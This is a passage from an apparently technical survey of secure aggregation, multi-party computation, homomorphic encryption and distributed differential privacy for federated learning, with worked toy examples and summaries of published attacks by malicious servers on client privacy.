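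The servers can check any number of multiplications at once. The client finds a polynomial *f* that passes through all the first factors and a polynomial *g* that passes through all the second factors. Their product, *h*, must pass through all the results. The client sends shares of *h*, and the servers work out their own shares of *f* and *g*. They pick a random point *r* and check that *f*(*r*) × *g*(*r*) = *h*(*r*). If the client lied about any result, the two sides of this equation can agree at only a few points. With 1,000 multiplications and a field of about 2¹²⁸ numbers, a false proof has less than a one in 10³⁵ chance of passing. The servers exchange only a few hundred bytes per client, however long the test is.

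Prio can check that a value is well formed, but not that it is true. It can stop a car from reporting a speed of 100,000 km/h, but not from reporting 90 when it is travelling at 60. Proofs about model updates, which are much longer, raise further problems.

Prio also needs more honest servers for a correct result than for privacy. One honest server is enough to keep the inputs hidden, but any dishonest server can publish a wrong total or cause the others to reject an honest client's report. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh accept this risk because a system has only a few servers, run by known operators, so it may be possible to remove a faulty one by other means.

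Many statistics can be computed from sums if clients encode their values suitably. If each client submits *x* and *x*², the two totals give the variance, although they also reveal the mean. For a histogram, each client submits a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position for its bin. The exact median doesn't fit this approach, because if *n* clients hold values between 1 and *n*, the encoding's length has to grow almost in proportion to *n*.

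### DAP and VDAF

Two internet drafts specify how separate organisations can run Prio together. One of them, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), sets out the cryptography, known as VDAF. It contains Prio3, a faster version of Prio with variants for counts, sums, vectors and histograms, and Poplar1, which counts how many clients' strings begin with a given prefix.

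*Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) defines DAP, the protocol that carries VDAF's messages over the web. DAP has exactly two aggregation servers, the Leader and the Helper. Clients upload their reports to the Leader, which forwards to the Helper its encrypted share. A Collector receives the two servers' partial sums and adds them. By default, the servers use each report at most once and do not release a total for fewer reports than an agreed minimum.

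Neither draft was final in late October 2026. VDAF comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the research counterpart of the standards body IETF, and is intended to become an informational document. According to the public record of IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), the research group adopted the draft in April 2022 and completed its last call in July 2026. The steering group's poll opened on 18 October, and none of the three members who had voted by 29 October objected.

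DAP is meant to become an IETF standard. Its working group planned to submit it for approval in December 2023 but reached consensus only in December 2025. The group's chair, Benjamin Schwartz, then noted in the history of an earlier draft by Pitman, Patton and colleagues (2026) that the text needed revision and depended heavily on VDAF, which was not ready. Draft 20, dated 21 October 2026, is still "waiting for write-up".

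During the review of VDAF, Stanislav Smyshlyaev raised the case of two organisations that each run a server and are also the only two clients. One honest server is then not enough, because the other organisation can subtract its own input from the total and learn the honest organisation's input. Hospitals that plan to run the servers themselves therefore need enough other participants as well as a trustworthy partner.

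### Multiplying hidden numbers

To add shared values, each party adds its own shares without communicating with the other. Multiplication is harder because of cross terms. If *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y* = *y*₁ + *y*₂, the product *xy* includes *x*₁*y*₂ and *x*₂*y*₁, and neither party holds both factors of either term.

The standard solution, which *SecureRouter* (2026) also uses, is a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Before the computation starts, the parties receive shares of a triple (*a*, *b*, *c*), in which *a* and *b* are random and *c* = *ab*. To multiply *x* and *y*, they reveal only the differences *x* − *a* and *y* − *b*, and then use the identity

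*xy* = (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*) + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + *c*.

With *x* = 6, *y* = 7 and the triple (2, 3, 6), both differences are 4, and the right-hand side is 16 + 12 + 8 + 6 = 42. The parties never see *a*, *b* or *c* in full. They might hold these shares, modulo 100:

| | *x* | *y* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 45 | 20 | 71 | 52 | 39 |
| Party 2 | 61 | 87 | 31 | 51 | 67 |
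| Hidden value | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Party 1 computes 45 − 71, which is 74 modulo 100, and party 2 computes 61 − 31 = 30. They add these to get 104, so *x* − *a* is 4. They find in the same way that *y* − *b* is also 4. Each party then multiplies its shares of *a* and *b* by 4 and adds its share of *c*, and party 1 also adds 4 × 4 = 16. Party 1 ends up with 47 and party 2 with 95. These are shares of 42, since 47 + 95 = 142, and the parties can use them in the next step without revealing the product.

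The parties learn nothing about *x* from the revealed 4, because *a* could be any number. But they can safely use each triple only once, because if they masked two secrets with the same *a*, the difference between the revealed numbers would equal the difference between the secrets.

Someone has to produce the triples. Prio's proof check needs only one multiplication per proof, and the client supplies the triple for it. Supplying a false triple doesn't help a client cheat, because the client must commit to the triple before the servers choose their random point. In other MPC systems, the parties either generate triples themselves with a resource-intensive protocol or rely on a dealer, an outsider who distributes shares of the triples in advance. The dealer knows *a*, so if a party tells it that *x* − *a* is 4, it can work out *x*. The dealer must therefore not collude with any party.

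### Why comparisons are harder

A neural network also has to compare numbers. ReLU, for example, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the parties need the sign of a hidden number. Working modulo 100, they can let 0 to 49 stand for themselves and 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. The shares 45 and 61 represent 6, but neither party can tell from its own share that the number is positive.

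Revealing a masked value doesn't show whether the hidden number is negative either. If the mask is 97, the number 6 becomes 103, which is 3 modulo 100. If the mask is 43, the number −40, stored as 60, also becomes 3. The hidden number is zero or positive exactly when the masked value is one of the 50 numbers that start at the mask, wrapping from 99 to 0. For a mask of 97, these numbers run from 97 round to 46, which includes 3, while for a mask of 43 they run from 43 to 92, which doesn't.

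The parties must therefore compare a public number with boundaries that neither may know, which they can do with function secret sharing. A dealer gives each party a key in advance, and each party applies its key to the public number to get a share of the yes-or-no answer.

Decimals require more comparisons. If 6 and 7 stand for 0.6 and 0.7, their product, 42, stands for 0.42. To get back to tenths, the parties have to drop the last digit, leaving 4. They can't each drop the last digit of their own share, because 47 and 95 would become 4 and 9, which add up to 13. They have to use a comparison to find out whether the sum of the shares wrapped around, then correct for it. They need to rescale like this throughout the network.

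Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use even harder functions. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, requires exponentials and a division. Layer normalisation requires an inverse square root, and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, is a curve that no single low-degree polynomial fits well.

A transformer ordinarily spends most of its computation on multiplying matrices, but under MPC most of the work is in the non-linear functions, according to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026). The parties can multiply two matrices in a single round of messages, while each non-linear function takes several. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) cites 2023 measurements in which softmax took 67.8% and GELU 18.6% of the time needed to run BERT-base under MPC.

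Many designers therefore change the model as well as the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* replaces the exponentials in softmax with ReLU and trains a model to work with the substitute. *SecDTD* (2026) describes hybrid systems that use homomorphic encryption to multiply matrices, and approximations or lookup tables for the other functions. A substitute can reduce accuracy, so a faster result does not always mean a better protocol. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for private transformer inference and found that better protocols contributed to the gains in 49 of them, but every headline speed-up also depended on changes to the model, the hardware or the method of counting overhead.

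### A language model on two servers

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) presents a system for running a transformer on a private prompt. The client splits its input into two shares and sends one to each of two servers, which both hold the same public model. A dealer has already given the servers masks, triples and function keys. Because the weights are public, each server can compute the linear layers on its own share.

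To compute a non-linear function, the servers reveal the masked input and split the function into pieces. For example, GELU is almost zero for strongly negative inputs and almost equal to the input for strongly positive ones, and a few simple polynomials can approximate the curve in between. One set of function keys gives the servers shares of the comparison results, and another gives them shares of the coefficients for the piece that applies. The servers then use triples to evaluate the polynomial without learning which piece applies.

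Earlier systems needed a separately designed protocol for each function, whereas FuseFSS generates every protocol from one kind of description. It ran BERT- and GPT-type models 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, the leading system of its kind, with the same accuracy. Private inference is still far slower than ordinary inference and limited to smaller models. Das and colleagues found that the largest model anyone had run under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. They project that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours of computing per token.

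The protection in FuseFSS assumes that both servers follow the protocol and that at most one of them tries to learn the input. It also assumes a dealer but doesn't specify who that would be, and every run uses up fresh masks, keys and triples. A company that also wants to hide its weights would have to secret-share them, which adds overhead to the linear layers. Das and colleagues add that even a system that hides both the input and the weights can reveal the length of the text.

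### Training on shares

Training under MPC is harder than inference because the parties must also work backwards through every function to compute gradients, then update the weights. Adam, a widely used update rule, divides by a square root for every weight at every step. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) explains that fine-tuning under MPC can protect the developer's model, the data owner's records and the resulting parameters, but applying MPC directly is inefficient.

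*VeilTune* (2026) reduces the work by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a public language model. The data owner and the adapter's owner compute the forward pass, gradients and Adam updates on secret shares, but only for the later layers, where the adapter sits. Nobody sees any intermediate result that depends on the adapter, and the adapter's owner receives only the finished weights. As with any trained model, those weights could still reveal some of the training data.

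Federated learning with secure aggregation avoids nearly all of these difficulties, because each client runs the network on its own readable data and only the final addition involves hidden numbers. Full MPC training is mainly worth using when the clients can't run the network this way, as when a hospital won't release its records and a company won't show the hospital its adapter.

### Adding under encryption

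A small group of organisations that needs only a sum can also use a single server with additively homomorphic encryption. The organisations encrypt their updates under the same public key, the server combines the encrypted updates, and whoever holds the private key decrypts the total.

Pascal Paillier published the classic scheme in 1999. A toy version uses the public number 15, which is 3 × 5. To encrypt *m*, an organisation picks a random number *r* that shares no factor with 15 and computes (1 + 15*m*) × *r*¹⁵ modulo 225, the square of 15. This gives 68 for *m* = 5 and *r* = 2, and 169 for *m* = 7 and *r* = 4. The server multiplies the two results and gets 11,492, which is 17 modulo 225.

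That 17 is an encryption of 12. Multiplying 1 + 15 × 5 by 1 + 15 × 7 gives 1 + 15 × 12 plus a multiple of 225, which disappears modulo 225. To decrypt 17, the key-holder uses the secret factors 3 and 5 to find the exponent 4, the smallest positive number divisible by both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1. Raising 17 to the power 4 gives 46 modulo 225. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 leaves 3, and multiplying by 4, which is its own inverse modulo 15, gives 12. Real keys use public numbers with more than 600 digits, whose factors nobody else can find.

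The server can also multiply an encrypted update by a public number, such as a hospital's patient count, which is enough for a weighted average. It can't multiply two encrypted numbers, though more powerful schemes allow this. Das and colleagues explain that in those schemes the server needs no further messages from the clients, but it can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it has to refresh the encrypted values, which takes a lot of computation. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh point out that, as with plain secret sharing, the server won't detect an absurdly large number submitted by a client.

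The organisations have to decide who holds the private key, because the key-holder must not collude with the server. If every organisation has a copy, any one of them can expose the others' data by passing the key to the server. If a separate party, such as a trustee, holds the key instead, the organisations have to trust only that party not to share it with the server.

The organisations can also split the key, so that decryption requires a partial result from at least *t* of them and nobody holds the whole key. Each organisation should then check that it is helping to decrypt a genuine total and not one member's update. This arrangement suits a few hospitals with reliable machines, but phones drop out too often for it, which is why Willow assigns decryption to a committee.

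### Who would have to collude?

The designs differ most in which parties would have to pool their information, or be breached, before anyone could read an individual update. In the table, *K* is the number of clients or organisations and *t* is the number needed to reconstruct a secret or decrypt.

| Design | Enough to expose an update | Absences that stop the result |
|---|---|---|
| One server, pair masks | The server and *t* clients, or fewer if the server lies about dropouts | The server, or more than *K* − *t* clients |
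| One server with a committee (Willow) | The server and half of the decryptors | The server, or too many decryptors |
| Prio | All the servers | Any one server |
| DAP | Both servers | Either server |
| Two servers and a dealer (FuseFSS) | Both servers, or the dealer and one server | Either server, or the dealer |
| Homomorphic encryption, every organisation has the key | The server and one organisation | The server |
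| Homomorphic encryption, separate key-holder | The server and the key-holder | The server or the key-holder |
| Homomorphic encryption, split key | The server and *t* organisations | The server, or more than *K* − *t* organisations |

Adding a server to Prio strengthens privacy, because one more operator would have to collude, but it also adds one more machine that can halt the computation. Raising *t* for a split decryption key involves a similar trade-off.

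Adding parties gives little protection unless they are independent. Geoghegan and colleagues warn that if both DAP servers keep unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage company, that company can reconstruct the clients' data, even if neither operator is dishonest. Two subsidiaries of one firm, or two servers with the same administrator, offer little more protection than a single server. A phone's owner can't tell from the protocol's messages whether the servers are independent. The DAP draft suggests that an app could show users who runs the servers and ask for their consent before uploading anything.

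Additive shares don't expire, so if both operators keep them, a merger or breaches of both operators years later would expose the updates just as collusion during the computation would. Operators can reduce this risk by deleting each share once they have added it to the total, but clients have to trust them to do so.

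## What can still be learned from the total?

Secure aggregation protects the inputs but not their sum, which depends on every client's data. The security proofs set no limit on how much that sum reveals.

### Subtracting one total from another

In the running example, three clients hold 5, 7 and 9. The total is 21 with client 3 and 12 without it. Anyone who sees both totals can subtract them to get 9, client 3's exact input, without removing any masks. This is called differencing, and it works whenever the inputs stay the same between totals, as with salaries or survey answers. By default, DAP servers may use each report at most once, which blocks the simplest form of differencing.

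Differencing is harder in model training because the updates change between rounds. After each round, the server sends out a new model and the clients compute new gradients, often on different examples. If clients 1 and 2 send 6 and 4 in the next round, the total without client 3 is 10, and the subtraction gives 11 instead of 9. In a large cohort, changes in the other clients' updates can easily obscure the update the attacker wants.

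An attacker can still learn about a single client by combining the totals from many rounds. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) inferred properties of one client's data from the totals of rounds with different groups of clients. A hospital that joins every round is therefore at more risk than a phone that joins once.

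### How leakage falls as the cohort grows

In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used mutual information to measure how much a total reveals about one client. Mutual information is the number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It takes one bit to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

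Their proof treats the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target's. It assumes an honest-but-curious server, clients whose data all come from the same distribution, and FedSGD, in which each client reports one gradient. For a single round it gives

leakage ≤ (*r*/2) log₂(*K*/(*K* − 1)) + *C*/((*K* − 1)*B*).

Here *K* is the number of honest clients that finish the round, *B* the number of examples in each client's batch and *r* the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary. *C* depends on *r* and on the shape of the gradients' distribution. For each direction, the first term is half a bit with two clients, 0.037 bits with 20 and 0.0007 bits with 1,000, so doubling a large cohort roughly halves the leakage. The limit adds up across rounds, so a client that takes part in ten rounds may leak ten times as much as in one.

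The proof's conditions exclude networks that use ReLU, so the experiments matter. Elkordy and colleagues divided two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures), among 50 simulated clients and estimated the leakage with a neural network. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32 images, one round of FedSGD revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's MNIST batch and less than 5% for CIFAR-10. Batches of 16 leaked more, around 4% for MNIST and 12% for CIFAR-10. Leakage also fell as the cohort grew when clients held different kinds of data, a case the proof does not cover.

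For federated averaging, the figure was below 0.1%, but the number of bits leaked was comparable. The percentage was lower mostly because Elkordy and colleagues divided by the information in a client's whole dataset instead of one batch. They also ran Zhu and colleagues' reconstruction attack on the totals, and the recovered images got worse at almost the same rate as the measured leakage fell. All their models were small, with fewer than 90,000 parameters.

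### Updates that stand out

A low average does not protect a client whose update is unlike the others. Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge this with an example. In a simpler version, three clients send (3, 1, 0), (2, 4, 0) and (1, 2, 0), and a fourth sends (2, 2, 6). The total is (8, 9, 6), and the 6 comes entirely from the fourth client. Adding a thousand more clients with a zero in that position would not hide it.

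Elkordy and colleagues consider this pattern very unlikely in real training and say it rarely appeared in their experiments. That is plausible for pictures of the same ten kinds of object but less convincing for text, because in many language models a word changes only its own row of the embedding. If only one client in the cohort has typed a rare surname, the surname's row in the total comes from that client alone, although the server may not know which client it was.

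### A test with two candidates

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) asked the narrower question of whether a server with two candidate updates can tell, from the total of a single round, which one a client sent. The server follows the protocol, knows the starting model and can simulate the other clients' training to learn what the sum of their updates usually looks like.

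Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which 60, 70 or 90 took part in the round. The models had a single layer, with 210 parameters for ADULT (census records) and 7,850 for EMNIST Digits (handwritten digits). For each model, they searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair easiest to tell apart, then ran 5,000 trials.

On the ADULT dataset, the server could reduce its false-positive and false-negative rates to 0.5% at the same time. Ngo and colleagues compare this with a published scale that counts 7% for both as not private. Raising the cohort from 60 to 90 clients barely improved privacy, and the server did even better on the larger model.

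The other clients' updates blur the difference between the two candidates in any one entry, but the server can combine the evidence from all the entries. Ngo and colleagues measure how far apart the candidates are in standard deviations of the blur. For a model with *m* parameters, they show that the distance for the worst pair of candidates is at least about

2√(*m*/(*K* − 1)).

Bringing this down to 1 would require a cohort with about four clients per parameter, or four million for a model with a million parameters. Even then, the server would guess correctly 69% of the time. Dividing the model into pieces and aggregating them separately doesn't help, because the leaks from the pieces add up.

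The test favours the server in one important way, because it compares two complete updates chosen for being so different, whereas an attacker usually wants to know about one record among the hundreds or thousands that a client holds. It is conservative in other ways, because the server sees only the first round and the clients' updates are independent, which is the best case for privacy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secure aggregation alone gives no formal protection against membership inference, but it doesn't show how often an attack on an ordinary record would succeed.

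### Why both results can be right

Both analyses depend on the ratio of parameters to clients. If all 7,850 entries of an update vary independently and follow a bell curve, and 90 clients take part, the first term in Elkordy and colleagues' formula comes to about 63 bits. They estimate that a batch of 32 MNIST images contains 18,144 bits, so the total reveals about 0.35% of it, far too little to reconstruct the images. But choosing between two candidates takes only one bit, so a leak that is a tiny share of the data can still be more than enough for membership inference.

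The two studies also focus on different clients. Elkordy and colleagues average over the updates that clients typically send, while Ngo and colleagues look for the two possible updates that are easiest to tell apart using the total. The average could reasonably reassure a hospital worried about someone reconstructing its scans, but it offers little reassurance to the hospital's one patient with a rare disease.

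### What the finished model keeps

Secure aggregation does not stop the finished model from memorising data. Apart from rounding, it produces the same sum as ordinary addition, and so the same model. Elkordy and colleagues cite memorisation as one reason leakage grows as training continues.

Simpler results carry the same risk. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes how institutions can find shared patterns in immune cells while secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution. The paper includes a membership test that checks how closely a donor's data fit the published patterns, since data used to produce the patterns tend to fit them better than outsiders' data do. The test needs only the merged result, which secure aggregation is designed to release.

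### Noise that appears only in the sum

To limit this kind of leakage, the clients have to change the result itself. The main method is distributed differential privacy, in which each client adds a little noise before secure aggregation.

In symbols, a randomised procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's records, and any set of outcomes *E*,

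P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

This limits membership inference. As *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) explains, the share of members that an attacker correctly identifies can be at most *e*^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members, plus δ. If δ is negligible and the attacker wrongly identifies 1% of non-members, it can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members when ε is 1 and 20% when ε is 3. When ε is 5, the limit is above 99%.

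The same rule can be used in reverse, as an audit, to find the lowest ε consistent with measured error rates. If the false positive and false negative rates are both 0.5%, secure aggregation alone cannot satisfy any ε below about 5.3 with a small δ. Ngo and colleagues found that even at ε = 7, δ would have to exceed 0.1. With 5,000 trials, they could not have detected an ε much above 7, so the true figure may be higher.

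Accuracy depends heavily on who adds the noise. Suppose the total from 100 clients needs noise with a standard deviation of 10 to protect any one client's contribution. A trusted server could add it once, but it would have to read the updates first. If the clients trust nobody, each must add the full amount to its own update, and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 100. With secure aggregation, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of 1. The variances add to 100, so the noise in the total has the required standard deviation of 10. Each client's noise is too small to protect its own update, but the server never sees that update separately. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) uses the same approach for sets of statistical queries.

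Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out the details for model updates:

1. **Clipping.** A client whose update is longer than a limit *c* shrinks it to that length. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). This caps the influence of any one client.
2. **Flattening.** All clients apply the same random rotation, which spreads large entries across the whole update and makes it less likely that the sum will wrap around.
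3. **Rounding.** Each client converts its update to whole numbers by random rounding, and tries again if the rounded version is too long.
4. **Noise.** Each client adds whole-number noise to every entry and reduces the result modulo *R*.
5. **Summing.** Secure aggregation adds up the noisy updates, and the server reverses the rotation and the scaling.

Let *z* be the standard deviation of the total noise divided by *c*. If rounding errors are negligible, one round satisfies the definition with

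ε ≤ 1/(2*z*²) + √(2 ln(1/δ))/*z*.

For *z* = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives 2.5. Repeated rounds weaken the guarantee, because an attacker can average out some of the noise over many totals. For a client that takes part in *T* rounds, √*T*/*z* replaces 1/*z* in the formula. After 100 rounds, the limit on ε rises to 36.5, and bringing it back to 2.5 would take ten times as much noise in every round.

### Discrete Gaussian and Skellam noise

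Differential privacy for machine learning usually uses noise drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. This noise takes real-number values, but secure aggregation requires whole numbers. Computers also cannot represent the noise exactly, and the resulting errors can break the privacy guarantee.

The discrete Gaussian keeps the bell shape but produces only whole numbers. The probability of drawing *x* is proportional to exp(−*x*²/2σ²), where σ sets the width. The sum of two such draws is not exactly a discrete Gaussian, which complicates the proof when each client adds its own noise. Kairouz and colleagues show that the difference is usually negligible. If σ² is 3 for both draws, the probability of any outcome differs from its probability under a true discrete Gaussian by less than one part in a trillion.

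*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) avoids the discrepancy by using Skellam noise, which is the difference between two independent draws from a Poisson distribution. A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a fixed time when they happen independently at a steady rate. For a variance of 4, a client draws two numbers from a Poisson distribution with an average of 2, say 3 and 1, and adds the difference, 2, as noise. The sum of independent Skellam draws is also a Skellam draw, so the proof works for any number of clients. Standard software can already generate Poisson numbers, whereas in 2021 engineers had to write their own code for the discrete Gaussian and risked serious mistakes.

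Skellam noise gives slightly weaker privacy than Gaussian noise of the same variance, but the gap shrinks as the variance grows. Its advantage over the discrete Gaussian is clearest when many clients each add very little noise, because the discrete Gaussian's discrepancy is largest in that case. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) still lists both mechanisms as ways to achieve distributed differential privacy.

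### Noise, bits and accuracy

Clients also have to decide how many bits to send for each entry. With a fixed number of bits, smaller rounding steps preserve more detail but make the sum more likely to wrap around. Kairouz and colleagues found that 16 bits were enough to nearly match the accuracy of Gaussian noise added by a trusted server. But in a test of predicting tags for Stack Overflow posts, 12-bit training failed at every privacy level except the weakest, ε = 15. Agarwal and colleagues report that Skellam noise also matched Gaussian noise on image and text tasks, even with few bits.

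These comparisons show that moving the noise from a server to the clients reduces accuracy only slightly, though the noise itself can still reduce it a lot. Kairouz and colleagues trained a next-word model with about four million parameters, using 1,000 clients per round. With *z* at about 0.5, ε was around 10, and with *z* at about 0.3 it was around 234, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. They also tried a *z* of 0.07 to prioritise usefulness, which must give an even larger ε.

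The reported values of ε also assume that nobody knows which clients took part in each round. That assumption is reasonable for an outside analyst who receives the model, but the server contacts the clients and knows who they are. The clients' data is therefore less private from the server than the reported values indicate.

Elkordy and colleagues tested adding noise to totals from 1,000 clients, using a simple model for MNIST. The model's accuracy fell below 50% at ε = 10 but stayed above 90% at ε = 5,000. Mutual information was only slightly higher at ε = 5,000 (0.046%) than at ε = 5 (0.034%). They conclude that a large cohort can provide privacy with little loss of accuracy. That holds for mutual information, which measures average leakage, but an ε of 5,000 gives an unusual client no meaningful guarantee.

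Small groups of organisations face the hardest choice between privacy and accuracy, because the server divides the noisy sum by the number of clients, so fewer clients means more noise in the average. With *z* = 2, each entry of the average has noise of 0.002*c* in a cohort of 1,000 and 0.4*c* in a group of five hospitals. The hospitals could aim to hide single records instead of a whole hospital's contribution. This protection is weaker but may need less noise.

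### When some of the noise is missing

When a client drops out, its share of the noise is lost, and the remaining clients have less protection than planned. The variance of the total noise falls in proportion to the number of clients that remain. In the example with *z* = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, losing a fifth of the clients raises the limit on ε for one round from 2.5 to 2.8, and losing half raises it to 3.6. Kairouz and colleagues found a similarly gradual decline in protection. The server can add the missing noise before it shares the result, but it will already have seen the less noisy total.

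Clients that collude with the server cause the same problem by telling it what noise they added, which the server can then subtract. A client could also leave out its noise, and the masks would hide the omission.

The simplest precaution is for every client to add more noise. If the designers count on only *H* honest clients out of *K*, those *H* must together supply all the required variance. Since nobody knows which clients are honest, every client adds 1/*H* of it, and the total has *K*/*H* times the variance it needs. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that on MNIST with 16 parties, accuracy fell as *H* shrank. With *H* = 1, the variance is 16 times what is needed, and the model was unusable at every finite ε tested. The paper's alternative protocol, in which the parties generate the noise jointly under MPC, matched the accuracy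 of centrally added noise at every privacy level tested.

Less surplus noise is needed when a few servers add it instead of the clients. In *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025), three servers hold shares of the total, and each adds noise with half the required variance. If one server subtracts its own noise, the noise from the other two still has exactly the required variance. The noise in the published total has 1.5 times the required variance.

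## What if the server does not follow the protocol?

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but in ordinary federated learning the server chooses the model, the clients that take part and often the software they run. The malicious-server proof for the 2017 protocol covers a server that lies about which clients have dropped out. It treats the clients' updates as fixed inputs and assumes that enough clients are honest. A server can undermine both assumptions without breaking any cryptography.

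### Different models for different clients

A client computes its update from the model it receives, so whoever sends the model has some control over the numbers that go into the sum. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) studied a server that sends different models to different clients in the same round.

In the more drastic of the two attacks, every client except the target returns an update of zeros, so the sum is the target's update. The server can then try to reconstruct the target's data as if there were no secure aggregation. The attack takes one round per target, needs no fake clients or prior knowledge of anyone's data, and works as well with a million clients as with ten. Even a perfect aggregation protocol would not stop it, because the correct sum is the target's update.

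The attack fails if the other clients notice it. Honest training almost never produces an all-zero update, so clients could refuse to send one. The server would then receive too few masked updates to unmask the total.

Pasquini and colleagues' other attack is much harder to notice because it can use as few as two of the model's parameters. It tests whether the target has just trained on a particular image. To prepare the attack, the server needs some images of the same general kind. On a small image classifier, the test was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images and more than 96% in the worst setting. It never failed to detect the image, but it sometimes mistook a similar image for the one it was testing for.

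Clients can block both attacks by checking that they all hold the same model. Each client computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of its model, signs it and sends it to the others. Any client that sees a mismatch stops. Pasquini and colleagues also propose building the check into the masks, which saves a round of messages. Each pair of clients computes its mask from both the shared seed and the model. In the running example, clients 1 and 2 both get 30 if their models match. If the models differ, client 1 might add 30 while client 2 subtracts 88. That leaves an error of 42 modulo 100, which the server cannot work out and remove.

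Like the malicious-server proof, both checks need a key directory that the server does not control, because a server that can invent clients' public keys can also forge their fingerprints. The checks also don't suit asynchronous training, where clients work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues call an efficient solution for these cases an open problem. A later survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), still recommends consistency checks.

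### The same altered model for everyone

A consistency check does not help if every client receives the same harmful model. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) assumes that an attacker can change the model's parameters and, within limits, its architecture, but not the clients' software. An outside organisation could be in this position if a company lets it train its own model on the company's network of phones. The attacker also needs to know roughly how some simple property of the data varies, such as the average brightness of images, and can estimate this from a small sample of similar data.

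Fowl and colleagues showed that a server can recover clients' images by altering the model it sends them. An alteration that made the model only about 1% larger let them extract an exact copy of one photograph, showing a car's licence plate, from an update that combined 16,384 images. They calculate that an attacker could expose one example in about every four batches, whatever the batch size, so adding more clients does not prevent the attack. With a larger alteration, they recovered most of a batch of 64 images almost perfectly. When clients took several training steps before sending their updates, about 70% of the images were still identifiable.

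The attacker cannot choose whose example appears. Nor can they tell which client it came from, unless it contains identifying information, such as a licence plate. If examples are too similar in the chosen property, the attacker recovers a blend of them.

The attack may not suit every kind of model. Pasquini and colleagues consider the extra layer unworkable in typical image models. But Fowl and colleagues note that many models for text and tables already contain suitable layers. In those models, the attacker has to change only the parameters, and can do so after training has begun.

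Clients may not be able to spot such a change by inspecting the parameters. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, point out that a client sees only occasional versions of the model and none of the other clients' data, so it has no foolproof way to tell manipulated weights from the results of honest training. They suggest publishing every version of the model so that outside experts can look for tampering. This would also give outside attackers a series of intermediate models to study.

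### A cohort of fake clients

Boenisch and colleagues also studied a server that creates fake clients, known as sybils, and selects them for the same round as its target. The server can then subtract their updates from the total to get the target's update. The fakes can be a small share of all registered clients, and the attack needs only a few rounds. This is technically feasible, since Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to Gboard's real training system for a study.

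The experiments also used an altered model and distributed noise. In a cohort of 50 clients with 20 images each, the share of the target's images that the server could recover individually depended on the number of genuine clients:

| Genuine clients, including the target | Images recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

Boenisch and colleagues' text gives 95% instead of 87% for a target surrounded only by fakes. The recovered images were noisy, but many were recognisable. The method also recovered sentences from film reviews.

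The noise gave little protection because each client adds only its share. If 99 of 100 clients are fake and add no noise, the standard deviation of the total noise falls to a tenth of what it should be. With *z* = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, as in the earlier example, the limit on ε for one round then rises from 2.5 to 36.5.

An independent key directory does not solve this problem, because the server can register its fake clients there before training starts. Requiring clients to prove they computed their updates correctly does not help either. Fake clients can train honestly and add the right noise, and the server can still subtract their updates because it knows them.

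Selecting clients at random, so that the server cannot choose them, is more promising. If 1% of a million registered clients are fake, a random cohort of 1,000 will contain about ten fakes. But if the server can register nine million fakes alongside a million genuine clients, about 900 of the 1,000 will be fake. Random selection therefore works only if something limits fake registrations. Hospitals that know one another can meet this condition fairly easily, but a phone's owner cannot check who the other clients are.

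Boenisch and colleagues also discuss systems in which clients decide for themselves when to take part. These are more complicated to run, and in 2023 the researchers knew of no prominent system that worked this way.

### Protection on the client's side

With local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update even if everyone else is dishonest. The guarantee holds against all three kinds of attack, but the model is less accurate than with distributed noise.

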